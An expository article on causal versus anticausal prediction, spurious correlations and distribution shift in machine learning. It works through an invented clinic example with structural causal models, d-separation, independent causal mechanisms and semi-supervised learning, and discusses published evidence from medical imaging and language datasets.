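# Causal and anticausal views of spurious correlation and distribution shift

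## Predicting when the data distribution changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the joint distribution of inputs and label in a predictor's training data and the one in the data it is used on. The label is the quantity predicted from the inputs. Shift does harm because predictors rely on associations. A program for reading chest X-rays may rely on anything in the image that accompanied the disease in its training data, and some of those associations hold in one hospital but not in the next. Many of the associations that fail to hold are spurious, which means that the feature and the label do not cause each other but are associated through a common cause or the way cases were selected.

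The causal approach to this problem involves identifying which processes produced the data, which of them differ between training and use, and which way causation runs. Predicting lung disease from smoking is causal prediction because smoking is a cause of the disease, while predicting it from a cough is anticausal because the cough is an effect. The computer scientist Judea Pearl pioneered the graphical tools for this kind of analysis within artificial intelligence research. Schölkopf (2019) recounts in *Causality for Machine Learning* that these tools had little connection to machine learning for a long time.

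### How the best predictor in training can fail

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization, picks from a family of candidate functions the one with the lowest average error on the training cases. Statistical learning theory guarantees that, given enough cases and a family that is not too rich, error on new cases will be close to error on the training cases. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, stress that this guarantee requires independent draws from one fixed distribution, the same in training and in use. Without that condition, the theory gives no bound on the error for new cases. Their example is a vision system that normally recognizes cows very well but misses one standing on a beach.

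An invented clinic shows how large the failure can be. The clinic wants to predict a lung disease from three things: whether the patient smokes, whether the patient coughs, and whether a small tag appears in the corner of the scan. Half the patients smoke. Half come from hospital A, which serves a district full of industrial dust and sends the sickest patients, and half from hospital B, in a cleaner district with just as many smokers. Hospital A puts a tag on every scan and B puts on none. A non-smoker from B has a 10% risk of the disease; smoking adds 20 percentage points and living in A's district adds 60. People with the disease cough with probability 65%, people without it with probability 35%. (These rates are absurdly high for a real disease, but they keep the arithmetic short.)

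Smoking alone gives the right diagnosis in 60% of cases, the cough alone in 65%, and the tag alone in 80%. Using all three is no more accurate than using the tag alone. Even a tagged patient who neither smokes nor coughs, the tagged patient with the most evidence against disease, has a 0.56 probability of disease. So the most accurate classifier on this distribution uses only the tag. Then the two hospitals exchange their imaging equipment. The dust, the smoking and the coughs do not change, but the tag now appears on B's scans, and the classifier's accuracy falls to 20%. More training data from before the exchange would not have helped, because the classifier was already optimal for that distribution.

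Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images were labeled as pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. A second network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Metal tokens that technicians place on the patient helped it do so, though most regions of the image were enough by themselves to identify the hospital.

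The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 looks worse than it is. The same network scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so the 0.931 depended heavily on telling the two hospitals apart. For better evidence, Zech and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in the same study, resampling the patients so that overall prevalence stayed at 5% and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the confidence intervals around its two scores overlap, so the internal rise is much better established than the fall in Indiana.

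Newer systems have the same weakness. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospital systems. Pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on microscope images of tissue, still encode the medical centre. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues clustered the features of one such model and compared the clusters with the centres and with the presence of tumour, on an index where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Before fine-tuning, the agreement was 0.46 with centre and 0.00 with tumour. After fine-tuning, it was 0.01 with centre and 0.67 with tumour, on centres not used in fine-tuning. Encoding the centre becomes harmful when centre and label are correlated. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026),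 most set-ups lost accuracy as that correlation grew, although two models pretrained on images together with text were robust on a set of breast-cancer slides.

### Mechanisms, diagrams and interventions

Saying exactly what changed at the clinic takes a description of how its data come about. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, that computes each variable from its direct causes and an independent noise term. With S for smoking, H for hospital, D for disease, C for cough and T for tag, the clinic's model is:

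- S := a fair coin toss
- H := A or B, by another fair coin toss
- D := 1 if N < 0.1 + 0.2·S + 0.6·[H = A], otherwise 0, where N is random noise spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the bracket equals 1 for hospital A and 0 for B
- C := D with probability 0.65, otherwise the opposite of D
- T := 1 if H = A, otherwise 0

The sign := marks an assignment, in which the right side produces the left, so it cannot be rearranged like an ordinary equation. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal diagram, a graph without cycles, with S → D → C and D ← H → T. The direct causes of a variable are its causal parents, so the disease has two, smoking and hospital.

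The arrow from hospital to disease represents the effect of the dust. In the pneumonia study, selection and labelling linked hospital and disease, rather than a common cause like the one at the clinic. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and that hospital's labelling procedure marked pneumonia more liberally.

The diagram also gives a way to write the joint distribution as a product, with one factor for each variable given its parents:

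p(s, h, d, c, t) = p(s) · p(h) · p(d | s, h) · p(c | d) · p(t | h)

Each factor is a mechanism, the process that produces one variable. The same distribution can be factored in many other ways, which Schölkopf calls "entangled" because their factors correspond to no process. The exchange of equipment replaces p(t | h) and leaves the other four factors unchanged. Since p(t | h) sums to one over t both before and after the exchange, the joint distribution of smoking, hospital, disease and cough stays the same. In a product that begins with the tag, p(t) · p(d | t) and so on, the same exchange lowers p(d | t) from 0.8 to 0.2 for tagged scans, even though the disease itself has not changed. The assumption that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same is called independent causal mechanisms.

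Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017) define an intervention in *Elements of Causal Inference* as replacing one or more of the assignments and keeping the others. For example, putting a tag on every scan sets T to 1, which is written do(T = 1) in Pearl's notation. Before the intervention, 80% of patients with tagged scans have the disease. Under do(T = 1) the rate is 50%, the same as for all patients, because the tag no longer depends on the hospital. Suppressing every cough with syrup would also leave the rate at 50%, but getting everyone to stop smoking would lower it to 40%. The exchange of equipment is also an intervention on the tag, but it replaces the tag's assignment with a new rule instead of a constant. An environment, meaning a setting with its own joint distribution, is then the original model with some of its assignments replaced.

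### Reading independence from a diagram

A diagram shows which variables can carry information about which others, before anyone looks at a number. Three patterns of arrows settle it.

Smoking, disease and cough form a chain, S → D → C. Smokers cough more because more of them have the disease. Among patients who all have the disease, whether someone coughs depends only on the noise term in the assignment for C, so knowing whether they smoke doesn't help predict it. In general, conditioning on the middle variable of a chain blocks the path.

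The disease, the hospital and the tag form a fork, D ← H → T. Tagged patients are sicker because both the tag and the dust are associated with hospital A. Within one hospital, every scan has the same tag, or none, so the tag is no longer associated with the disease. Conditioning on the middle variable of a fork blocks the path too.

Conditioning on a collider, by contrast, opens a path. In S → D ← H, two arrows meet at the disease, and smoking and hospital are independent among all patients but not among the diseased. A sick smoker comes from hospital A with probability 0.75 and a sick non-smoker with probability 0.875, since a person who fell ill without smoking probably breathed the dust. Conditioning on an effect of the collider, here the cough, also opens the path. Selection can create associations between independent variables in this way, because a dataset of only sick patients is conditioned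 on a collider.

D-separation combines the rules for chains, forks and colliders. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of a chain or fork on that path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither the collider nor anything downstream of it. If a set blocks every path between two variables, those variables are independent given that set.

### Causal, invariant and useful

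People discussing spurious correlation often conflate three properties of a feature: causing the label, having an invariant relation to the label (the same conditional relation in every environment considered), and helping to predict the label. The clinic's three features differ in which of these properties they have. The last three columns of the table give the share of patients with the feature who have the disease. In the last column, the equipment stays where it was, but three quarters of the patients come from hospital B.

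| Feature | Causes the disease? | Accuracy alone, in training | In training | After the exchange of equipment | With more patients from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Yes | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Cough | No, it is an effect | 65% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Tag | No, common cause only | 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

How well a variable predicts the target in training does not show whether it causes the target. The only cause on the list is the worst predictor. Peters and colleagues give a clearer example with three variables in a chain, X₁ → Y → X₂, where the step from Y to X₂ adds little noise. The mean squared error is 1 when predicting Y from its cause X₁ and about 0.1 when predicting it from its effect X₂, even though no intervention on X₂ changes Y.

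A feature can have an invariant relation to the disease without causing it. The cough does not cause the disease, but its relation to the disease stays the same when the equipment is exchanged, whereas the tag stops being a useful predictor. A rule of keeping only the causes would discard the cough, even though it is safe under that change and more accurate than smoking.

The last column fits the causal view less well. When the mix of patients changes, the figure for smoking changes even though smoking is a cause of the disease, and so does the figure for the cough. The spurious tag's figure stays the same, because the tag stands in for the hospital, which is also a parent of the disease. The whole mechanism, p(d | s, h), the probability of the disease given all of its parents, stays fixed under both changes. Conditioning on all the parents also works in a well-known medical case, where a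 model learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) traces the unstable part of that association to the hospital's policy on intensive care, and shows that the risk of death given pneumonia, asthma and admission to intensive care would be the same under any such policy.

A relation is invariant only with respect to a particular set of changes. *I-SPEC* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2020) calls a conditional distribution of the label stable with respect to a stated set of environments if it is the same in all of them. The paper considers a developer whose training hospitals differ in equipment but happen to share their imaging protocols. A search for invariant relations will find some, but the developer cannot tell from the data that they break under a different protocol.

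An effect of the disease can also be an unsafe predictor, even if the disease produces it in the same way everywhere. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) gives an example in which lung cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers, the records omit smoking, and prescription policy varies between hospitals. Cancer and aspirin affect pain in the same way at every hospital. But smoking and local policy both influence aspirin use, which in turn affects pain, so conditioning on pain opens a path between policy and cancer. The probability of cancer given pain therefore differs between hospitals. The cough in the clinic example does not have this problem only because the disease is its sole cause.

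On the causal view, predictors built on stable mechanisms keep working under changes that make predictors built on other correlates fail. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen argue for this approach as a route to generalization beyond the training distribution. In the clinic example it works by construction, since a classifier that uses the cough is right 65% of the time both before and after the equipment exchange. But choosing the cough requires knowing the causal diagram and knowing that the tag's mechanism is the one that will change. The cough classifier is also 15 points less accurate than the tag classifier until the exchange happens. Anyone who puts the chance of an exchange below one in four would do better, on average, to keep using the tag.

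## Deciding whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs

Anyone building a predictor has to decide whether the task is causal, like predicting a disease from smoking, or anticausal, like predicting it from a cough. There may also be a hidden confounder that causes both the inputs and the label. The joint distribution alone is not enough to decide, because it factors both as p(x) · p(y | x) and as p(y) · p(x | y), and in at most one of these products do the factors correspond to causal mechanisms.

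### Two forms of independence

Schölkopf distinguishes two forms of the principle of independent causal mechanisms, influence and information. The influence form, already used in the clinic example, is that one mechanism can change without changing the others. Peters and colleagues illustrate this with the altitude and average temperature of cities. Austrians and Swiss may have built at different heights, but the physics that makes high places cold is the same in both countries, so p(temperature | altitude) carries over. The reverse conditional, p(altitude | temperature), does not carry over because it depends on where people chose to build.

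In the information form, knowing one mechanism gives no information about another. This can hold in a single dataset where nothing has changed. The variables themselves can still be dependent. For example, altitude and temperature are strongly associated, but knowing exactly how air cools with height gives no information about where the cities are.

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, made the information form exact. They measure the information in an object by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Two objects x and y have K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y) bits in common, which is the saving from describing them together. They are algorithmically independent if that saving is zero, up to a constant that depends on the programming language. For a cause C and an effect E, the principle becomes

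K(P(C, E)) = K(P(C)) + K(P(E | C)) ≤ K(P(E)) + K(P(C | E))

No description of the joint distribution is shorter than one that describes the cause and the mechanism separately. A description that starts with the effect and then gives the cause conditional on the effect is usually longer.

In the toy clinic example, when three quarters of the patients come from hospital B, 35% of all patients have the disease, and the cough rates are 65% with the disease and 35% without it. These three round numbers determine the joint distribution of disease and cough. The same distribution can be described in the reverse order by the share of patients who cough (0.455), the probability of disease given a cough (0.5), and the probability of disease without one (49/218).

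The last fraction is awkward because the reversed factors mix the two mechanisms. Write π for the share of patients with the disease. Then

p(cough) = 0.35 + 0.3π

p(disease | cough) = 0.65π / (0.35 + 0.3π)

Both reversed factors depend on π and the cough rates. When π falls from 0.5 to 0.35, the share of people who cough falls from 0.50 to 0.455, and the probability of disease given a cough falls from 0.65 to 0.50. The factors change together, which violates the influence form. They also violate the information form, because anyone who knows the two cough rates can count coughs, solve for π and compute p(disease | cough) without seeing any diagnoses.

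The same thing happens without noise. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1 and let Y = X². The distribution of X gives no information about the squaring function. But the density of Y is 1/(2√y), which is also the slope of √y, the function that maps Y back to X. As Schölkopf recounts, Daniušis and colleagues introduced a measure of this dependence between distribution and function in 2010, and showed that if it is zero in the causal direction, it is positive in the other. There are exceptions, such as Y = X, where the two directions look the same.

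The inequality is a postulate about the world, not a theorem. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) points out that for two individual objects the total description length is the same in either order, so the asymmetry must come from the added assumption that mechanisms are independent. No one can compute K either, although data compression gives a usable substitute. Inferring the direction from data alone therefore requires further assumptions, and a builder who knows how the data arose is usually better off using that knowledge.

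### What each kind of change implies

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues worked out what the principle implies for prediction when the causal direction is known and there is no hidden confounder.

| What is new | Inputs cause the label | Label causes the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs have a different distribution | p(y \| x) still holds | Either p(y) or p(x \| y) changed, and the remedy depends on which |
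| The label has a different distribution | Either p(x) or p(y \| x) changed, and the remedy depends on which | p(x \| y) still holds, and Bayes' rule gives the new p(y \| x) |
| More unlabelled inputs, same distribution | No help | Possible help |

If the inputs cause the label, the principle gives no reason to expect p(y | x) to change when the input distribution p(x) changes. A shift in which p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same is called covariate shift. The fitted function may still need adjusting, because training on limited data favours simple functions that fit well where the training inputs were common, and the new inputs may lie elsewhere.

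If the inputs are effects, the same observation is ambiguous. Suppose the share of coughers at the clinic rises from 50% to 56%. The disease may have spread from 50% to 70% of patients, in which case a cough now means disease with probability 0.81. Or a cold may have raised the cough rate by 6 points among patients both with and without the disease, in which case the probability is 0.63. The share of coughers alone can't distinguish these cases, but richer inputs sometimes can. Schölkopf and colleagues sketch how under strong assumptions, such as additive Gaussian noise.

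A change in the label distribution is easier to interpret in anticausal prediction than in causal prediction. In anticausal prediction the label causes the inputs, so the natural reading is label shift, where the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs given the label stays the same. In causal prediction the inputs cause the label, so the change has more than one possible explanation. For example, lung disease may rise because more people smoke or because smoking has become more harmful. Only the second possibility changes p(y | x), a change called concept shift.

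An example from Schölkopf and colleagues shows why anticausal prediction depends so heavily on the distribution of the label. They set X = Y + noise, where the label Y and the noise are independent and uniform. Suppose Y ranges from 0 to 10 and the noise from −1 to 1. The best guess of the effect X given Y is Y, whatever the distribution of Y. The best guess of Y given X is X in the middle of the range but not near the ends. At X = 0, Y must lie between 0 and 1, so the best guess is 0.5. Plotted against X, the best guess of Y has slope ½ up to X = 1, slope 1 up to X = 9, and slope ½ after that. If Y ranged only from 0 to 5, the second bend would move to X = 4, and the best guess at X = 5.5 would drop from 5.5 to 4.75. (The curve bends only if the two ranges differ in width. If they are equally wide, it is a straight line, though it still depends on the distribution of Y.) Schölkopf and colleagues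 therefore recommend that anticausal predictors generally model p(x | y) first and then invert it with Bayes' rule.

### When unlabelled data should help

The boldest of these predictions, in the last row of the table, concerns semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones. Unlabelled cases can improve only the estimate of p(x). In causal prediction, p(x) carries no information about p(y | x), so unlabelled cases should not help. In anticausal prediction, p(x) is a mixture of the classes' input distributions, and its shape may show where the boundaries between classes lie.

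The usual justifications for semi-supervised learning fit this account. One is that inputs in the same cluster have the same label, and another is that the boundary between classes runs through a region with few inputs. Both assume a link between p(x) and p(y | x), which the principle rules out when the inputs cause the label. Schölkopf adds the example of co-training, which relies on two sets of features being independent given the label, as they normally would be if the label were their only cause.

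In *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022) derived how fast the excess risk, the expected loss beyond that of the best possible predictor, shrinks with m labelled and n unlabelled cases. When both sets come from the same distribution, the excess risk in causal learning shrinks like k/m, where k is the number of values the input can take, so the rate does not depend on n. In anticausal learning it shrinks like (k′ + 1)/(m + n), where k′ is the number of classes. With two input values, two classes, 100 labelled cases and 10,000 unlabelled ones, these rates are 2/100 and 3/10,100 respectively. The rates are for large samples and omit unknown constants, so their ratio is only a rough guide to any real problem.

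The anticausal rate also requires that the unlabelled data determine the parameters of the mixture. The clinic's cough example doesn't meet this condition, because unlabelled coughs give only one number, the share of patients who cough, and there are three unknowns: the prevalence and the two cough rates. Counting coughs is useful only after labelled cases have supplied the cough rates. A continuous measurement with a bell curve for each class can meet the condition, since unlabelled data can reveal both curves and a few labels then show which curve belongs to which class. When the condition holds, Wu and colleagues find that unlabelled cases from a new population are enough even if both p(y) and p(x | y) have changed there. In causal learning, by contrast, a change in p(y | x) leaves an error that no amount of old labelled data or new unlabelled data removes.

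### Tests on existing datasets

*Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011), a working paper, made the prediction before the data analysis was done. For that analysis, Schölkopf and colleagues re-examined results from three earlier studies and ran no new experiments. They used their own judgement to sort the datasets into three groups: causal, anticausal or confounded, and unclear. They put a dataset in the second group if at least one feature was an effect of the label or shared a hidden common cause with it. They classed a dataset as causal if they believed that its inputs and label were associated mainly because the inputs caused the label.

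They began with eight benchmark datasets on which an earlier study had compared 11 semi-supervised methods with two standard classifiers, using 100 labelled cases. The semi-supervised methods helped on most of the anticausal or confounded datasets but did not help significantly on the causal one. However, only one dataset was causal, and the semi-supervised methods were not extensions of the standard classifiers, so the comparison also mixed different kinds of algorithm.

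The next, cleaner set had 26 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection for machine learning, and six classifiers, each run with and without self-training. In self-training, a classifier labels some of the unlabelled cases and then trains on them, so without unlabelled data it is the same as the original classifier. Self-training lowered the error on several of the anticausal or confounded datasets but did not significantly lower it on the three causal ones.

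The regression experiments, in which the label is a number, used 31 datasets. Before the analysis, seven were classed as anticausal, nine as causal and the rest as unclear. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets and usually made little difference on the causal ones. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test of whether unlabelled data helped gave p = 0.0156 for the anticausal group and p = 0.6523 for the causal group.

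These results fit the prediction, but they are weaker than the p-values suggest. With seven datasets, 0.0156 is the lowest p-value that a two-sided test of this kind can produce, and it means that all seven moved in the same direction. The p-value of 0.6523 means that the test on nine datasets did not detect a benefit, but it does not show that there is none. Schölkopf and colleagues did not report a direct test of the difference between the two groups. The sorting is also a concern because someone else might have classified some of the datasets differently.

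### The direction of data collection in language processing

*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to text, where the record of how people made a dataset often shows the causal direction. In summarization, someone writes the summary from the article, so predicting the summary is causal. In sentiment classification of reviews, the writer's opinion causes the text, so predicting the opinion is anticausal. Translation between English and Spanish can be either, because some sentence pairs began in English and others in Spanish, and training sets usually mix them.

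Jin and colleagues first tested the principle itself. They assembled six translation datasets in which they knew which text was the original, and measured how many bits neural networks needed to encode each dataset with the original first and with the translation first. Encoding the original first took fewer bits in five of the six. For English originals with Spanish translations, it took 2,080 kilobits, compared with 2,427 for the translation first. The exception was French originals with English translations, where encoding the original first took 759 kilobits, compared with 703 for the translation first. They knew of no reliable way to compute the statistical significance of such differences, and they suggest that the small size of some datasets, or grammar and meaning common to both languages, may explain the exception.

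They then built an artificial case in which they controlled the causal direction. They enciphered English sentences by moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which is reversible, and added noise to whichever text was meant to be the effect. They scored the networks by BLEU, a measure of overlap with the correct output. Unlabelled data raised the score by 1.84 and 4.05 points in the two causal tasks and by about 38 points in each of the two anticausal tasks. But the method for using unlabelled text trained the network to remove noise from sentences, and only the anticausal tasks required turning noisy text into clean text. Some of the gap may therefore come from the choice of method.

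Their survey of published results is closer to practice. Semi-supervised learning improved performance by an average of 0.04 points across 55 causal results (standard deviation 4.23) and 1.70 points across 50 anticausal results (standard deviation 2.05; p = 0.011 for the difference). They also surveyed domain adaptation, which here means using a small labelled set from a new population to adjust a model trained elsewhere. Under the principle, this should work better in the causal direction, where the mechanism carries over to the new population. The average gain was 5.18 points across 22 causal results and 1.26 points across 11 anticausal ones (p = 0.023).

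The averages matched the prediction on a larger sample than in 2012, but the causal results vary so widely that knowing the direction is little help in predicting whether unlabelled data will help on a particular task. Jin and colleagues also warn of selection bias, and of tasks that show larger gains because more people have worked on them. They recommend recording which text came first for every pair, which takes little effort. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) repeats this advice and suggests putting a marker for the direction in front of the input, so that a model can treat the two kinds of pair differently.

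### Asking how the labels came about

Most cases yield to a few questions about the history of the data.

1. What is the label: the recorded value, or the state of the world that the record stands for?
2. Which came into existence first, the input or the label, and did someone or something produce the second from the first?
3. If somebody altered the input by hand before the label existed, would the label come out differently? If somebody altered the label before the input existed, would the input?
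4. If neither would change the other, what do both depend on?

Whether the label causes the image can depend on how the data were collected, as handwritten digits show. Suppose a researcher tells a writer to draw a 2. Changing the instruction would change the drawing, so the label causes the image and recognition is anticausal. If the writer instead chooses a digit, draws it and then records the label, changing the label would not affect the drawing. As Peters and colleagues explain, the writer's intention is then a common cause of image and label, even though the two set-ups can produce the same joint distribution. The distinction hardly matters for the prediction about unlabelled data, which is the same for anticausal and confounded problems.

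When an annotator labels a photograph, the causal direction depends on which label is the target. Predicting the word the annotator types is a causal task, because a different image would have led to a different word. Predicting which animal was in front of the camera is anticausal, because the animal caused the image. If annotators rarely make mistakes, the two labels nearly coincide, and unlabelled photographs may help even though the recorded label came after the image. The labelling is also not independent of the distribution of images, since annotators learned the word "cow" in a world where images of cows form a recognizable group. In such cases, the order of events is a poor guide to the value of unlabelled data.

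The same task can be causal in one dataset and anticausal in another. Jin and colleagues contrast two question-answering datasets. For SQuAD, annotators received a piece of text and made up a question about it, so predicting the answer from the question is anticausal. For Natural Questions, the questions were search queries and the answers came later, so the same task is causal.

Many problems have inputs of both kinds, and then the questions have to go feature by feature. von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, consider predicting a disease from risk factors, which are causes, and symptoms, which are effects. If the risk factors affect the symptoms only through the disease, then

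p(disease | risk factors, symptoms) ∝ p(disease | risk factors) · p(symptoms | disease)

The predictor does not depend on the distribution of the risk factors, so it still holds in a region with more smokers. It fails if the region also affects the symptoms directly, because symptoms are then a collider between region and disease.

Unlabelled records can help through the relation between risk factors and symptoms. At the clinic, 53% of smokers and 47% of non-smokers cough, a 6-point gap that can be measured without any diagnoses. The gap is the product of two effects, because smoking raises the risk of disease by 20 points and the disease raises the rate of coughing by 30. Estimates of the two effects must therefore multiply to 0.06, so a better estimate of one improves the other. von Kügelgen and colleagues reduced classification error on synthetic data with a method that uses this relation.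 But the method needs a correct diagram. Real smokers cough even without a lung disease, and if the diagram omitted the direct arrow from smoking to coughing, the 6-point gap would lead to the wrong estimates.

When a rule produces the label, whether the inputs cause the label depends on whether they include the quantities the rule uses. Suppose a hospital's software flags every patient whose blood sugar exceeds a threshold. If blood sugar is an input, the task is causal and the mechanism is the rule. A model cannot learn the threshold from unlabelled patients, and a change in the threshold is a concept shift. If the inputs are only symptoms such as thirst, the problem is confounded, because the patient's condition causes both the symptoms and the flag. Unlabelled patients might then help a model predict the flag.

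### Where the principle is doubtful

Peters and colleagues note that independence may fail in systems whose parts have been tuned to one another by design or evolution. A virtual-reality headset is a designed example. It tracks the wearer's head and redraws the scene to match, so what appears in front of the eyes depends on where the wearer looks from. An eye adapted to the light in its surroundings is an evolved example. Its sensitivity to different colours reflects which colours are common there, so the mechanism carries information about the distribution of its input.

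People also tune mechanisms to one another. Jin and colleagues treat writing a question and answering it as independent processes, but they concede that a teacher who knows the pupil may adjust the question to suit them. Hidden confounders also weaken the contrast between causal and anticausal tasks, and when a confounder is strong, the two kinds of task may behave much alike.

When two variables affect each other, the question of which causes which has no single answer. A heater warms a room, and the room's temperature switches the heater on and off. Averaged over a day, heating and temperature cause each other, so any causal diagram of them must contain a cycle. Time stamps usually remove the cycle, because heating now affects the temperature in ten minutes, which affects the heating after that. Physical laws about equilibrium pose a similar difficulty. The ideal gas law relates pressure,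 volume and temperature, but which one is the cause depends on which quantity an experimenter sets and which ones are free to respond.

Using a predictor can also create feedback. Schölkopf gives the example of a credit score based partly on an applicant's debts and address. Applicants can raise their score by paying off debts, which probably makes them more likely to repay the loan, or by moving to a richer neighbourhood, which probably doesn't. Paying off debts changes the distribution of an input that is a cause of repayment, but the relation between debt and repayment can still hold. When applicants move to raise their score, address becomes a worse predictor of repayment than it was in the training data.

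## What training data can and cannot reveal about causal structure

Training data alone rarely reveal the causal direction when the history of the data leaves it unclear. Several causal diagrams usually fit the same distribution, and more cases from that distribution do not narrow the choice.

At the clinic, 32.5% of patients have both the disease and a cough, 32.5% have neither, 17.5% have only the disease and 17.5% have only a cough. These figures came from D → C, but C → D can produce them too, if a coin toss decides who coughs and the disease then matches the cough with probability 0.65. A hidden confounder can also produce them, such as an unrecorded infection that half the patients carry, if disease and cough each match it independently with probability 0.774.

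The three models differ only in their predictions about interventions. A syrup that suppresses every cough lowers the disease rate from 50% to 35% if the cough causes the disease, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Curing everyone lowers the share of people who cough from 50% to 35% if the disease causes the cough, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

A lack of association does not establish a lack of causal effect either. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe a treatment that half the patients receive, with a recovery rate of 50% among both the treated and the untreated. The treatment may do nothing. But there may instead be four equally common types of patient: two that always recover, one that never does, and one that recovers only with treatment. If doctors treat the type that never recovers and one of the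 two that always recover, the data are the same, but treating everyone would raise the recovery rate to 75%.

### What independence tests can recover

A third variable makes it possible to distinguish some of these causal structures, given two assumptions. The Markov assumption is that each variable, given its causal parents, is independent of everything that is not downstream of it. This implies that every d-separation in the diagram corresponds to an independence in the distribution. The faithfulness assumption is that the distribution has no other independences.

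The chain from smoking through disease to cough implies only one independence, between smoking and cough given the disease. The reversed chain implies the same independence, as does the fork in which disease causes both smoking and cough, so no independence test can separate the three. Diagrams that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, but they can still imply very different effects of interventions. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, X, Z and Y are each 0 or 1, and each step of a chain copies the previous value with some chance of error. If that chance is 10%, setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82 under X → Z → Y, and 0.50 under Y → Z → X.

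In a collider, two variables cause a third, and the two causes are independent until someone conditions on their shared effect. Two diagrams are Markov equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them.

One collider can determine the direction of other arrows. Suppose an analyst has unlimited records of smoking, hospital, disease and cough, and there are no hidden confounders. Smoking and hospital are independent among all patients but dependent among the diseased, so both arrows point into the disease, making it a collider. If the cough also caused the disease, smoking and coughing would be independent overall. They are dependent, so the disease causes the cough. The analyst now has the whole diagram for these four variables, including the direction of the arrow between disease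 and cough, which data on those two variables alone could not determine.

Adding the tag violates faithfulness. Because the tag is an exact copy of the hospital, the hospital carries no further information about the disease once the tag is known, and the diagram does not imply that independence. The analyst therefore cannot tell whether the dust at hospital A or the tag itself makes people ill. The treatment example also violates faithfulness, because the doctors' choices exactly cancel a real effect. Almost every choice of probabilities for a diagram gives a faithful distribution, but people deliberately design rules like the tag's that do not. Near-cancellations also cause problems in practice, because a small sample may not reveal the weak dependence that remains.

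### The causal hierarchy theorem

Pearl sorts questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers questions such as how many coughing patients have the disease. Doing covers questions such as how many would have it if everyone took the syrup. Imagining covers questions such as whether a treated patient who died would have lived without the treatment. The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues states that, for almost every structural causal model, the complete answers at one level do not determine the answers at the next. "Almost every" means that the probability of drawing an exception at random from any smooth distribution over models is zero.

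Observational data alone never determines the effects of interventions. If the observed variables depend on one another, a rival model can generate all of them from a single hidden cause with the same joint distribution, and in that model setting one variable never affects another. If they are independent, a rival model can contain an effect that cancels out, as in the treatment example. Accuracy after a mechanism changes depends on the effects of an intervention, so training data alone cannot determine it.

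The theorem allows for every possible causal model of the observed variables. Assumptions that rule out some of these models can make a causal question answerable from the data, and Bareinboim and colleagues stress that they have not proved causal inference impossible. Faithfulness is one such assumption, though for two statistically dependent variables it does not rule out either causal direction.

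### Using the shape of the noise

In an additive noise model, the effect equals some function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. An analyst fits each variable as a function of the other and checks whether the residuals, the parts that the fit leaves unexplained, are independent of the input. If they are independent in only one direction, that direction is the causal one.

In the earlier example, X = Y + noise, with Y uniform between 0 and 10 and the noise uniform between −1 and 1. Predicting X from Y leaves residuals spread evenly between −1 and 1, whatever the value of Y. When we predict Y from X, the spread of the residuals depends on X. At X = 5, Y lies between 4 and 6, so the residual can be as large as 1, but at X = −1, Y can only be 0, so the residual is 0. We can infer from this dependence that Y is the cause.

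With a linear function and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, the method cannot decide. Let X be Gaussian with variance 1, and let Y = X + N, where N is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Y then has variance 2, and the best prediction of X from Y is Y/2. Write M = X − Y/2 for the residual. Its covariance with Y is

cov(X, Y) − ½ var(Y) = 1 − 1 = 0

If X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the residual from a linear regression of either variable on the other is independent of the predictor, because zero covariance implies independence for jointly Gaussian variables. A linear model with independent additive noise therefore fits equally well in both directions. If the function is nonlinear or the noise is non-Gaussian, an additive noise model usually fits in only one direction, with a few special exceptions.

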